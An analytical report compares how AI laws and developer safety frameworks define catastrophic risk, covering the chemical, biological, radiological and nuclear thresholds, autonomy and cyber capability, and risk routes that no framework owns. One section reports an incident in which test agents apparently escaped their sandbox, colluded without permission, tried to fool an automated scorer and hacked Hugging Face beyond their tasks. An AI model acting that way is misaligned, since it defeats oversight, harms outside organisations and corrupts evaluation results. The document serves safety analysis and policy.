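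The main argument for defining harm by its size is that lawmakers can't foresee every route to a disaster. When the California legislature passed SB 53, it named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its concerns, and the law's three causes follow them closely. If the next serious threat takes another form, developers will have no duty under SB 53 to assess it until the legislature notices it and amends the law.

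California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The statute doesn't require the same review for its definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines the harms the law covers. In New York and Illinois, agencies must publish annual reports that can recommend changes to any part of their state's law, starting in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

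A definition based on size can also miss slow or repeated harm. An earlier draft of SB 53 applied to more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered that figure to 50. But the draft also covered a single "scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, while the final law mentions only a single incident. A group that used a model to poison ten people a month for a year might have met the draft's test, but it would meet the final one only if the poisonings counted as one incident.

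Nobody can test for a number of deaths, but a company could use the number as the starting point for a search. It could ask a few people with access to all its results to list the ways a new model might help kill 50 people, then check which of those ways a team already covers. The group would miss some, but it might think of the bombing, which nobody working from the states' three causes has any legal reason to consider.

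This suggests using the two methods for different purposes. A list is better for setting tests, thresholds and penalties, while a size definition is better for finding harms the list has missed, provided someone is responsible for applying it. The Code comes closest to this arrangement, with four named risks and a separate search for others, although its search uses broad types of harm instead of a number. In the states, the size test can't find missing harms because it applies only to harms already on the list.

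Audits won't fill the gap by themselves. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers have followed the part of the law that covers their frameworks. Those frameworks only have to address catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so auditors have no duty to ask about harms outside the three causes. But auditors must assess each company's internal controls, including which senior staff it has put in charge and whether those staff have enough authority, so they could at least find out whether someone is actually responsible for each listed risk.

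### California's plans for mandatory standards

On 18 November 2026, the California governor's office published recommendations that would go further, described in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving them to write their own, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

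The recommendations would also let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This extends the list-based approach, because the state could restrict an ability without first showing that a particular incident would kill a certain number of people. Such a cap would suit a danger that is hard to measure in deaths, but it would not address the bombing or the manipulated election.

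The recommendations are not law, and none of the main ones announced would change the definition of catastrophic risk. Mandatory standards could still widen the scope in practice if the state decides what independent testers must test and includes subjects that the 2025 definition leaves out. If it starts from the three causes instead, developers would face stricter tests for the same harms.

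## What happens to chemical weapons when they share a threshold with biological ones?

When companies put chemical and biological weapons under one threshold, they mostly test for biological risks and apply the result to both. Chemical weapons get many of the same safeguards but have almost no tests of their own. Laws list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but OpenAI and Anthropic set no threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons in their voluntary frameworks.

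### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's compliance framework treats chemical and biological threats unevenly in its CBRN tiers. The middle tier covers helping novices to "create known biological or chemical threats". One way into the top tier involves a dangerous new threat, and OpenAI's example is one "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent", meaning a germ in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks as most dangerous. The other way, completing the whole production process without human help, applies only to a "regulated or novel biological threat".

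If a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known chemical weapon by itself, the text, read literally, would place it in the middle tier with models that only coach a novice, because the weapon is neither new nor biological. A model that could do the same with a regulated virus would reach the top tier. The Preparedness Framework has the same wording, so the difference could decide whether OpenAI has to halt development. OpenAI makes an overall judgement about each model, so it could still treat the chemical case as Critical, but the text doesn't require it to.

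According to a footnote in the OpenAI Preparedness Framework, the company promises safeguards against both kinds of weapon but prioritises biological tests because of the "higher potential severity of biological threats relative to chemical ones". It uses those tests as indicators for the whole category, so a model's "biological and chemical" rating depends mainly on biological tests.

This reason fits the Critical level better than the High level. At Critical, OpenAI is worried about a new germ that could kill millions. At High, it describes the danger as a greater "likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terror events" using known weapons. How often attacks happen depends partly on which weapon attackers find easiest to use, and that may not be the one that could kill the most people.

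Anthropic used to have levels for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its July 2026 policy has two levels that cover only chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its safety reports. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

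CB-1 is broader than OpenAI's middle tier in one respect, because it includes the word "obtain". A group that steals a toxic industrial chemical hasn't created anything, but it has obtained something it could use as a weapon. Anthropic says in a footnote that CB-2 is meant for weapons with "consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". A chemical weapon would have to do as much harm as a pandemic to qualify, so although CB-2 mentions both kinds of weapon, in practice it describes a biological one.

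In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum recorded Google DeepMind's threshold as significant help to a poorly resourced actor with "dual-use scientific protocols", leading to a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event. This wording doesn't specify a type of weapon, so a chemical attack that killed a hundred people would fit it as well as an epidemic would. Testers can infer from the phrase about protocols that they should examine laboratory work, but not which weapons to cover. DeepMind revised its framework that September, so the current text may differ.

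In the same brief, Amazon and Microsoft refer to CBRN weapons or threats without separating the four types. Meta lists chemical and biological work together in one threshold and only biological protocols in another. The consensus the Forum reported among companies covers only biological threats.

### Why nuclear and radiological weapons are set aside

OpenAI gives two reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working one is classified, so OpenAI concludes that "nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". An attacker also faces physical barriers, including the need to obtain fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion.

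If an attacker can't get the material, a model's advice matters less, and a company can reasonably spend its time elsewhere. But secrecy doesn't indicate how large the risk is, only that someone with clearance has to do the testing. OpenAI says it will work with national security officials on how to assess the risk. For now, it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons and checks how well they do so. Those checks don't measure how much help a model could give someone who got past the refusals.

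Neither reason fits radiological weapons well. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it needs no fissile material or secret bomb design. Hospitals and factories routinely use radioactive sources. In Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, scrap collectors opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died, and the authorities screened more than 100,000 people for contamination.

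OpenAI has prioritized nuclear risks over radiological ones in its research because it expects them to be more severe. This makes sense under the Preparedness Framework, which sets a high threshold for severity, but less sense under the compliance framework, where property damage alone can meet the lower threshold. Radiological contamination could cause such damage by making buildings unusable, without killing many people.

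Anthropic's voluntary policy comes closest to covering nuclear weapons with its threshold for AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Weapons development is one example of such a field, but Anthropic says its evaluations will cover only AI research for now.

### How chemical and biological weapons differ

Some diseases pass from person to person, so a small release can harm people far away. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so the harm it does depends on how much the attacker has and how many people it reaches. This difference is the strongest reason to put biology first, although some biological agents, such as anthrax, don't spread easily between people.

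Chemical weapons seem to have been easier for small groups to use. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group, tried both kinds. Its attempts to release biological agents killed nobody, but its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, where thousands more sought medical treatment. In the United States, anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them. States have killed far more people with chemical weapons than small groups have, including thousands in the Iraqi attack on Halabja in 1988.

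A few cases can't show how likely either kind of attack is today, and Aum's record can be used to argue for or against testing models on chemical weapons. If a group without AI could carry out a chemical attack in 1995, a model may add little. OpenAI tracks only harms that people couldn't have caused with the tools available in 2021, so this is a reason to concentrate on biology. But Aum had money and trained chemists. A model that let people without either carry out such an attack would add a great deal, and measuring that help would require a chemical test.

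Controls on materials also differ between chemical and biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their precursors, and an international body inspects industrial sites. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Much of the protection in biology comes from restrictions on who may hold dangerous germs and from companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. A chemical attacker may therefore have more trouble obtaining enough material than a biological one, although industry uses many toxic chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't list.

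The obstacles for attackers also differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesizes that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially the kind learned through practice, and the company built its tests around it. Chemists also rely on practical skill, but a large chemical attack needs much more material than the release of a contagious germ. Quantity, safe handling and delivery are therefore likely to be larger obstacles, and a test about virus experiments provides little evidence about them.

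A made-up example shows how these differences affect priorities. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 100 people from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. It also raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Expected deaths rise by 2 a year from the chemical attack and by 20 a year from the epidemic, even though the chemical attack is a thousand times more likely. On these numbers, a company with one team should start with biology. If the chance of an epidemic were 20 times lower, the company should start with chemistry.

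The legal threshold of 50 deaths weakens the argument for prioritising biology because of its severity. A chemical attack five times as deadly as the one in Tokyo would meet that threshold, but would fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries unless many survivors were badly hurt. OpenAI wrote its reason for prioritising biology with the higher threshold in mind, then repeated it in a compliance framework that uses the lower one.

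### What the tests of 2026 measured

The table counts the chemical and biological evaluations in three safety reports published with new models in 2026. It leaves out tests by outside organisations.

| Model and date of report | Automated biological tests | Automated chemical tests | Chemical work described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | 5 | 0 | Monitoring and blocking of some content |
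| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 5 | 0 | Expert red-teaming |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10, with 2 being retired | 0 | Safeguards that cover chemical risks |

OpenAI used four of its ten tests to decide whether Astra had reached High. Three consist of questions about fixing failed laboratory work, and the fourth also tests practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Astra passed OpenAI's warning level on three of the four. On one of those three, it passed the 80% level only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI treated Astra as High in the joint category as a precaution.

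The joint rating triggered chemical safeguards for Astra without a chemical test. But OpenAI added that laboratory studies of uplift might eventually change its conclusion. If a biological study showed that Astra gives novices little practical help, OpenAI could lower the joint rating and relax chemical safeguards without any evidence about chemistry.

OpenAI is replacing two of its older tests for the Critical level with three new ones and keeping one other. In these four tests, the model predicts how changes to proteins affect their function, how viruses enter cells and how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. Astra did not reach the warning level on any of them. These results provide little evidence about whether it could help an expert design a new toxic chemical. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra separately, but its tests also covered only biology.

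OpenAI's threat modelling also emphasizes biology. Under its "Biological and Chemical" heading, OpenAI describes a novice seeking a known pathogen at the High level and an expert seeking a new pathogen at the Critical level. It wrote three detailed scenarios to test its safeguards at High, each with a different pathogen. It also held a workshop on the Critical level with 25 experts, including virologists and synthetic biologists, but doesn't mention any chemists. In one set of tests, attackers tried to trick Astra into giving harmful help, and OpenAI groups their prompts under biology, violence and cybersecurity. Some prompts may have involved chemicals, but the results don't show how well the safeguards work against those.

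Anthropic is more direct about the gap, stating in its July report on Claude Opus 5 that it did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. It also skipped expert red-teaming and studies with human participants for biology, because it judged the model no more dangerous than the earlier Mythos 5. It still ran five automated tests of biology but none of chemistry. To reduce chemical risk, it monitors use of the model and blocks high-priority weapons content that has no legitimate purpose.

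Of the three reports, only the September report on Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a separate chemical result. Anthropic asked experts in chemical and biological defence to develop attack scenarios with the model, then rate how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant the model added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant it matched a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to 3, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median score was 2.

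The median chemistry score was higher than the median biology score, although biology is supposed to be the more sensitive indicator. With three people, the difference could easily be chance, and because each expert rated their own scenario, the scores may differ because of the scenarios as much as the model. The ratings are also weak evidence about CB-1, which concerns novices, because experts can spot mistakes that novices would miss. Reviewers across the exercise found that the model guessed some quantities and made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more.

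None of the three reports gives results from an uplift study of novices in chemistry, which would be the most direct measure of how much a model helps them.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the website LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2. It criticises the reliance on so few experts, such as the three who judged chemical weapons. It also notes that Anthropic gave outside testers a version of the model to assess some other risks, such as autonomy, but has disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risks. Outside assessment would be most useful for chemical risks, because there are no automated tests to compare with the experts' opinions.

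Anthropic's emphasis on biology isn't new. The contents list of its 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* has only one subsection under "CBRN evaluations", on biological risk.

### One threshold or two?

Shared skills are a good reason to keep chemical and biological weapons under one threshold. A model that can plan a long laboratory procedure, find the error in a failed experiment and help someone order supplies could be useful in either field. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design genetic sequences, an ability the company says could contribute to many threats, from more dangerous pathogens to new toxins.

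Toxins are hard to classify as either chemical or biological weapons. Ricin, for example, comes from a plant but can't reproduce, and both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention cover it. If a company had one team for germs and another for chemicals, each might assume that the other was responsible for toxins.

The safeguards also overlap, since refusals, blocked answers and account bans work in both fields. Because the threshold is shared, a finding in biology triggers the chemical safeguards. A separate chemical threshold with no tests for it could leave chemistry with less protection than it has now.

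The case for giving chemical weapons their own threshold depends on how well biology tests predict chemical risk. A joint threshold fails if a model becomes dangerous in chemistry while its biology scores remain low. This matters less for the most advanced models, since OpenAI and Anthropic already apply safeguards to both subjects at the lower level. It matters more for smaller models and for the upper levels, where neither company has concluded that its model crossed the threshold.

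No public evidence shows a model that is more capable in chemistry than in biology, but companies have published too few chemical results to rule one out. The evidence therefore supports separate chemical tests more clearly than a separate chemical threshold. OpenAI could keep its joint High level and require a chemical result before lowering a model's rating. It could also extend its top tier to a model that makes a chemical weapon by itself, which would only require changing "biological threat" to "biological or chemical threat".

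Companies could also check whether the biology tests are a reliable substitute for chemistry tests. They could give several generations of older models a set of safe chemistry troubleshooting questions, with human expert scores for comparison, and see whether the models' scores rise in step with their biology scores. If they do, testing mainly biology is a sensible way to save experts' time. If chemistry scores rise sooner, biology scores are a poor warning sign for chemical weapons.

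## Are autonomy and cyber capability harms in themselves or means to other harms?

Breaking into computers can be a severe harm in itself, as when an attack shuts down a hospital, and it can also be a step towards other harms. Autonomy, such as the ability to work alone for days, causes harm only through what a model does with it. OpenAI's categories roughly follow this distinction. Cyber capability has had its own thresholds since 2023, while autonomy lost most of its thresholds in 2025 and is now treated mainly as something that makes other risks worse. In July 2026, OpenAI models that combined the two abilities broke into another company's systems during a safety test, and OpenAI's thresholds did not prevent the break-in.

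### Two ways to classify an enabling capability

A developer can give an enabling capability its own domain. A specialist team tests new models for it, and a model that crosses the threshold gets safeguards designed for that ability. This makes clear who has to run the test. But the team will usually set the threshold where the ability could cause severe harm on its own, so lower levels of it don't trigger safeguards. In the invented three-part plot, the plotters only need to break into a weakly defended system. The model can help them do that, but the cyber team passes it because it can't help with anything harder.

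The alternative is to treat the capability as a factor that raises the risk in every other domain. A biology team would assess what the model knows about pathogens and whether it could run a long laboratory project unattended or break into a supplier's ordering system. Strong results would lead the team to lower its threshold or add safeguards. This approach can catch risks from combined capabilities, but only if someone measures the capability and passes the result to every team, and each team has decided in advance how to use it.

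Teams that test only their own subject can miss a gain in autonomy. Suppose a plan takes 20 steps and a model working alone gets each step right 95% of the time. It will complete the plan about 36% of the time. A later model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about 82% of the time. On tests of single steps, the gain would be only four percentage points, and every team might call its own result minor. The calculation is crude because real models can notice and repair mistakes, but reliability over long tasks is much of what people mean by autonomy.

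OpenAI's 2025 framework uses both approaches. It gives cyber its own thresholds, while its Research Categories include abilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks.

A High rating in biology and chemistry requires safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the safeguards against theft. A High rating in cyber requires both, and also requires safeguards against a misaligned model when the model is used at large scale inside OpenAI. Protection against a model acting by itself therefore depends mostly on the model's cyber rating.

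Two critics objected to this soon after the framework came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, notes that cyber is the only category that clearly triggers misalignment safeguards. Long-range autonomy might trigger them too, but OpenAI lists this only as a "potential response", and the post questions whether OpenAI will measure the Research Categories at all. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that OpenAI says several categories could lead to harm by a misaligned model but requires the safeguards in only one.

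### How autonomy changed category

Under OpenAI's 2023 thresholds, as quoted by thezvi, a model was High in autonomy if it could do open-ended, novel machine-learning work that took a significant step towards self-improvement. It was Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world at a profit with little human instruction, copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the security of the day, or do AI research entirely by itself. None of these descriptions mentions a victim, and OpenAI treated a model that could spread outside its control as dangerous whatever the model went on to do.

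In April 2025, OpenAI divided the category into three. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved the other two to the Research Categories, saying that its threat models for them were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories get. One of these is long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete a threat such as a cyberattack without human direction. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources to keep going.

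The new definition of replication covers only severe harm that a model causes without using an ability from a Tracked Category, so a model that kept itself running by hacking into other people's servers would count under cyber instead. OpenAI plans to make replication a Tracked Category if a model becomes able to replicate. It would therefore have to write the thresholds and choose the safeguards after it already had such a model.

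thezvi argues that a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, especially for autonomous replication. A sufficiently capable system may find a route that its makers never listed. He also thought the threat was already close, citing results that week from a new replication test called RepliBench. In his view, a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become problems, and OpenAI had replaced its old search for unknown dangers with a promise to revise the list once they became known.

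OpenAI's reasons are practical. Without a threat model, testers can't tell which results should worry them, and engineers can't tell which safeguards would be enough. Autonomy is also part of what customers pay for, as when an assistant finishes a long programming job alone. A threshold for autonomy by itself could hold back useful products without showing what would make them safe to release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is otherwise critical, but it welcomes the Research Categories and the removal of the "unknown unknowns" category, on the grounds that the category never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it.

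Much of this disagreement depends on whether a company has to know the harm before it can choose a safeguard. In biology it does, because a model can't refuse dangerous questions unless someone has decided which questions are dangerous. For a model acting by itself, general safeguards such as monitoring and human approval can work whatever the model is trying to do. A company still has to decide when to use them, but it could do so by measuring the model's autonomy, without working out in detail who would be harmed and how. This makes thezvi's objection a stronger reason to monitor autonomous models than to halt their release.

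Another of his objections has held up well. He noted that OpenAI planned for malicious users and misaligned models but not for mistakes or the dangers of several AI systems interacting.

### Autonomy as part of loss of control

Autonomy was again graded on a scale from May 2026, when OpenAI included it in the loss-of-control tiers of its compliance framework. The tiers combine a model's ability to work alone with its ability to deceive people.

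| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive and avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

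OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. Combining the two abilities makes some models hard to place. A model that works as well as an expert for days but does not try to hide what it is doing fits the left column of Tier 2 and the right column of Tier 1.

The tiers reintroduce autonomy as part of one domain, with little indication of how it affects the other domains. OpenAI defines each category's tiers separately and gives no rule for a model that reaches the middle tier in both cyber and loss of control. The document applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, but it also covers models used only inside the company in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

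### What cyber thresholds measure

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on how well defended a target is and how much human help the model needs, not on what the target controls. A model that could break only into weakly defended networks would stay below the High threshold, even if one of those networks ran a town's water supply or held a laboratory's stock records.

OpenAI describes consequences beside each threshold. At the Critical level, it warns that a single attacker could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. These consequences explain why OpenAI takes the level seriously, but testers don't have to estimate them to apply the threshold.

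This omission makes sense because testers can check whether a model has broken into a system, but they can't measure what a future attacker would do once inside. The omission also matters less at the Critical level, because a model that can attack many hardened systems by itself can presumably attack weak ones too. Safeguards for such a model should therefore block many of the harms that would follow from an intrusion.

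The gap is below OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability, which requires automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that models might greatly help human hackers before they automate anything. In OpenAI's compliance framework, a model that gives material help to live attacks using known methods is in the lowest of the three cyber tiers. One of OpenAI's examples for that tier is a coordinated campaign affecting several organisations.

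Other developers have drawn the line differently. One cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered a model that would let an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. This threshold takes some account of an intrusion's consequences. Meta's framework of February 2025 included the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, which is closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

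None of these thresholds accounts for what an intrusion would add to a biological, chemical or manipulation plot. OpenAI's warning about models strong in both cyber and autonomy comes closest, since a biology test result means little if the model can interfere with the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI measures cyber ability partly with ExploitGym, a test that requires a model to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The company runs the test without its product safeguards to learn the most a model can do. In July 2026 it ran the test on several models, confining each agent (a running copy of a model, equipped with tools) to an isolated virtual computer.

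The agents found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cyber, also took part.

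Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

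The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many records to review that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so much of what follows about the company's response comes from OpenAI itself.

The incident fell into at least three risk categories. OpenAI identifies the staff involved only by function, so the table gives responsibilities as far as OpenAI's accounts allow.

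| Category | What happened | Who dealt with it | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Agents found and used previously unknown flaws in real systems | Staff running the cyber tests | The tests measured the ability but didn't stop its use outside the task |
| Misalignment | Agents tried to cheat, ignored the limits of their task and worked together without permission | No named owner; an internal team saw some of the behaviour in late May | OpenAI had suitable monitors but wasn't running them on these tests |
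| Containment | Agents reached the internet and other organisations' systems | Security staff and incident responders | Security alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

Capability thresholds did not catch any of this. GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating led to safeguards for customers, but testing a model against the threshold requires turning some of those safeguards off. A company that treats cyber as a serious risk domain has good reason to push its models hard in these tests, which makes the tests more dangerous when the models are also persistent.

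Ordinary security monitoring raised the alarm several times. On 27 June, an alert about unusual network activity led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A service outage led to another alert on 5 July. Security staff repaired the affected service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

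Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked its agents to the attack the next day, a week after the intrusion had ended. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

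OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so that result partly reflects hindsight. An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, since the staff who investigated the 27 June alert let the run continue.

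### Where the incident fits in OpenAI's categories

The agents carried out a cyberattack over several days without human direction, which closely matches OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy. Their behavior also partly resembles the replication category, since they gathered access and computing resources they hadn't been given. But they did so by hacking, and OpenAI's definition excludes harms that depend on a tracked ability such as cyber.

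The loss-of-control tiers fit less well. Agents tried to deceive the scorer unprompted, which goes beyond the narrow deception in Tier 1. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Yet the agents discussed these attempts openly in their chain of thought, and OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't alter the logs that its graders and monitors see. Tier 2 requires a model that can reliably evade that kind of monitoring.

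An incident that OpenAI calls a "warning shot" about loss of control therefore doesn't show that a model had reached the middle tier. It also doesn't show that the model was below that tier, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and seem to have made little effort to hide from people.

The incident also provides some evidence that autonomy works as a factor. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join these discussions. The cyber skills measured by a standard test may have been much the same throughout, while persistence affected how the agents used them.

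In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of a finished product. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, but such a large drop suggests that a model's cyber rating alone is a poor guide to what it will do in a particular setting.

### Which decisions might have changed

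OpenAI's decision to run the tests without chain-of-thought monitoring is the one that would most likely have been different. The company already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. It had underestimated the research model's abilities, so a rule that depended on an estimate of autonomy might have failed too. But GPT-5.6 Sol already had a High cyber rating, so a rule requiring misalignment safeguards in every test of a High cyber model would have covered at least its runs without a new estimate.

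OpenAI's 2025 framework included part of this rule, linking misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy and to large-scale internal deployment of a High cyber model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, but it is unclear whether the company counted a test as a deployment. Treating autonomy as a factor would have helped only if the rule had clearly applied to testing.

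The advice on 27 June might also have been different if unauthorised communication between agents had automatically counted as a misalignment warning, whatever the subject of the test. The responders would then have had a reason to call in alignment researchers before letting the run continue. In a cyber test, a model that attacks software is doing what the testers want, so the responders may have seen the alert as a side effect of a normal run, though OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning.

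Classification would have done less to prevent the restart on 7 July. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand how significant the communication was. Vaughan found the same problem at NASA, where one group's knowledge didn't reach the people making the decision. Even with a perfect list of categories, the leaders wouldn't have received the May observations, but a person or team responsible for unauthorised agent behaviour might have passed them on.

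OpenAI also had separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, and the July events belonged under both. OpenAI says it is now setting clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

In August, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of a cyber threshold, without relying on a cross-domain rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the Hugging Face incident had made them more urgent.

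OpenAI's response to the Astra finding shows how a domain threshold can also work as a factor. The threshold concerned cyber, but OpenAI introduced monitoring for all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and tests unrelated to hacking. It has since required chain-of-thought monitoring for tool-using training and tests of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the subject.

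The July incident can't show whether the same approach would help with biological or chemical risks. The agents stole credentials and a limited amount of private data, far below every severity definition, and the harm stayed within computer systems. To find out how much autonomy adds in biology, a developer could give the same model its biology tasks twice, once as single questions and once as a long project that the model must finish alone. If the ratings differed, the biology team would need the autonomy result before it could rate the model.

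## Which routes to mass casualties have no owner?

The July attack on Hugging Face fell within domains that OpenAI was already testing, but some routes to mass casualties fall outside every tested domain. The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google currently publish set no threshold for conventional explosives, armed drones or physical sabotage of infrastructure. The companies rely on their rules for customers instead. Interference with military decisions is covered only in part, and no company tests whether a model would help someone seize political power.

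### Seven routes in four documents

The table covers OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the EU's Code of Practice. Google's framework has replaced the Google DeepMind version in METR's survey. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second framework, and where a company's two frameworks differ, the table gives the fuller coverage.

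A route is "owned" if the document sets a threshold that fits it, because somebody then has to run the test. It is "named" if the document mentions the route, or a category that includes it, but sets no fitting threshold. "Usage policy" means the company only bans the use in its rules for customers. "Absent" means the document leaves the route out.

| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | EU Code |
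|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, for comparison | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned |
| Radiological release | Named | Named | Owned | Owned |
| Conventional explosives | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy | Absent |
| Armed drones | Named if the model acts alone, otherwise usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy | Absent |
| Physical sabotage of infrastructure | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy | Named |
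| Interference with military decisions | Owned in part | Owned in part | Owned in part | Owned in part |
| Seizure of political power, other than by manipulating the public | Absent | Named | Absent | Named |

The Code leaves thresholds to its signatories. According to the passage METR quotes, they must write measurable risk tiers for every systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The Code's four named risks therefore count as owned. OpenAI's public summary has no such tier for harmful manipulation, but the full document the company gives the EU's AI Office may. "Absent" in the Code's column means only that the Code doesn't name the route; a signatory could still add it after its own search for other risks.

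OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the general CBRN category in their compliance frameworks to cover radiological release, which OpenAI's upper tiers leave out. Google has one critical level for all four kinds of weapon. A model reaches that level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Google judges this by "reference scenarios" that it doesn't describe, so it's unclear whether they include a radiological one.

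None of the three companies publishes the name or post of the person responsible for any single domain. Anthropic comes closest, with a Responsible Scaling Officer who is responsible for carrying out the whole policy. Google writes that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities across the organisation, but does not publish who has them. "Owned" in the table therefore means that a company has set itself a test to run, which is weaker than naming an owner.

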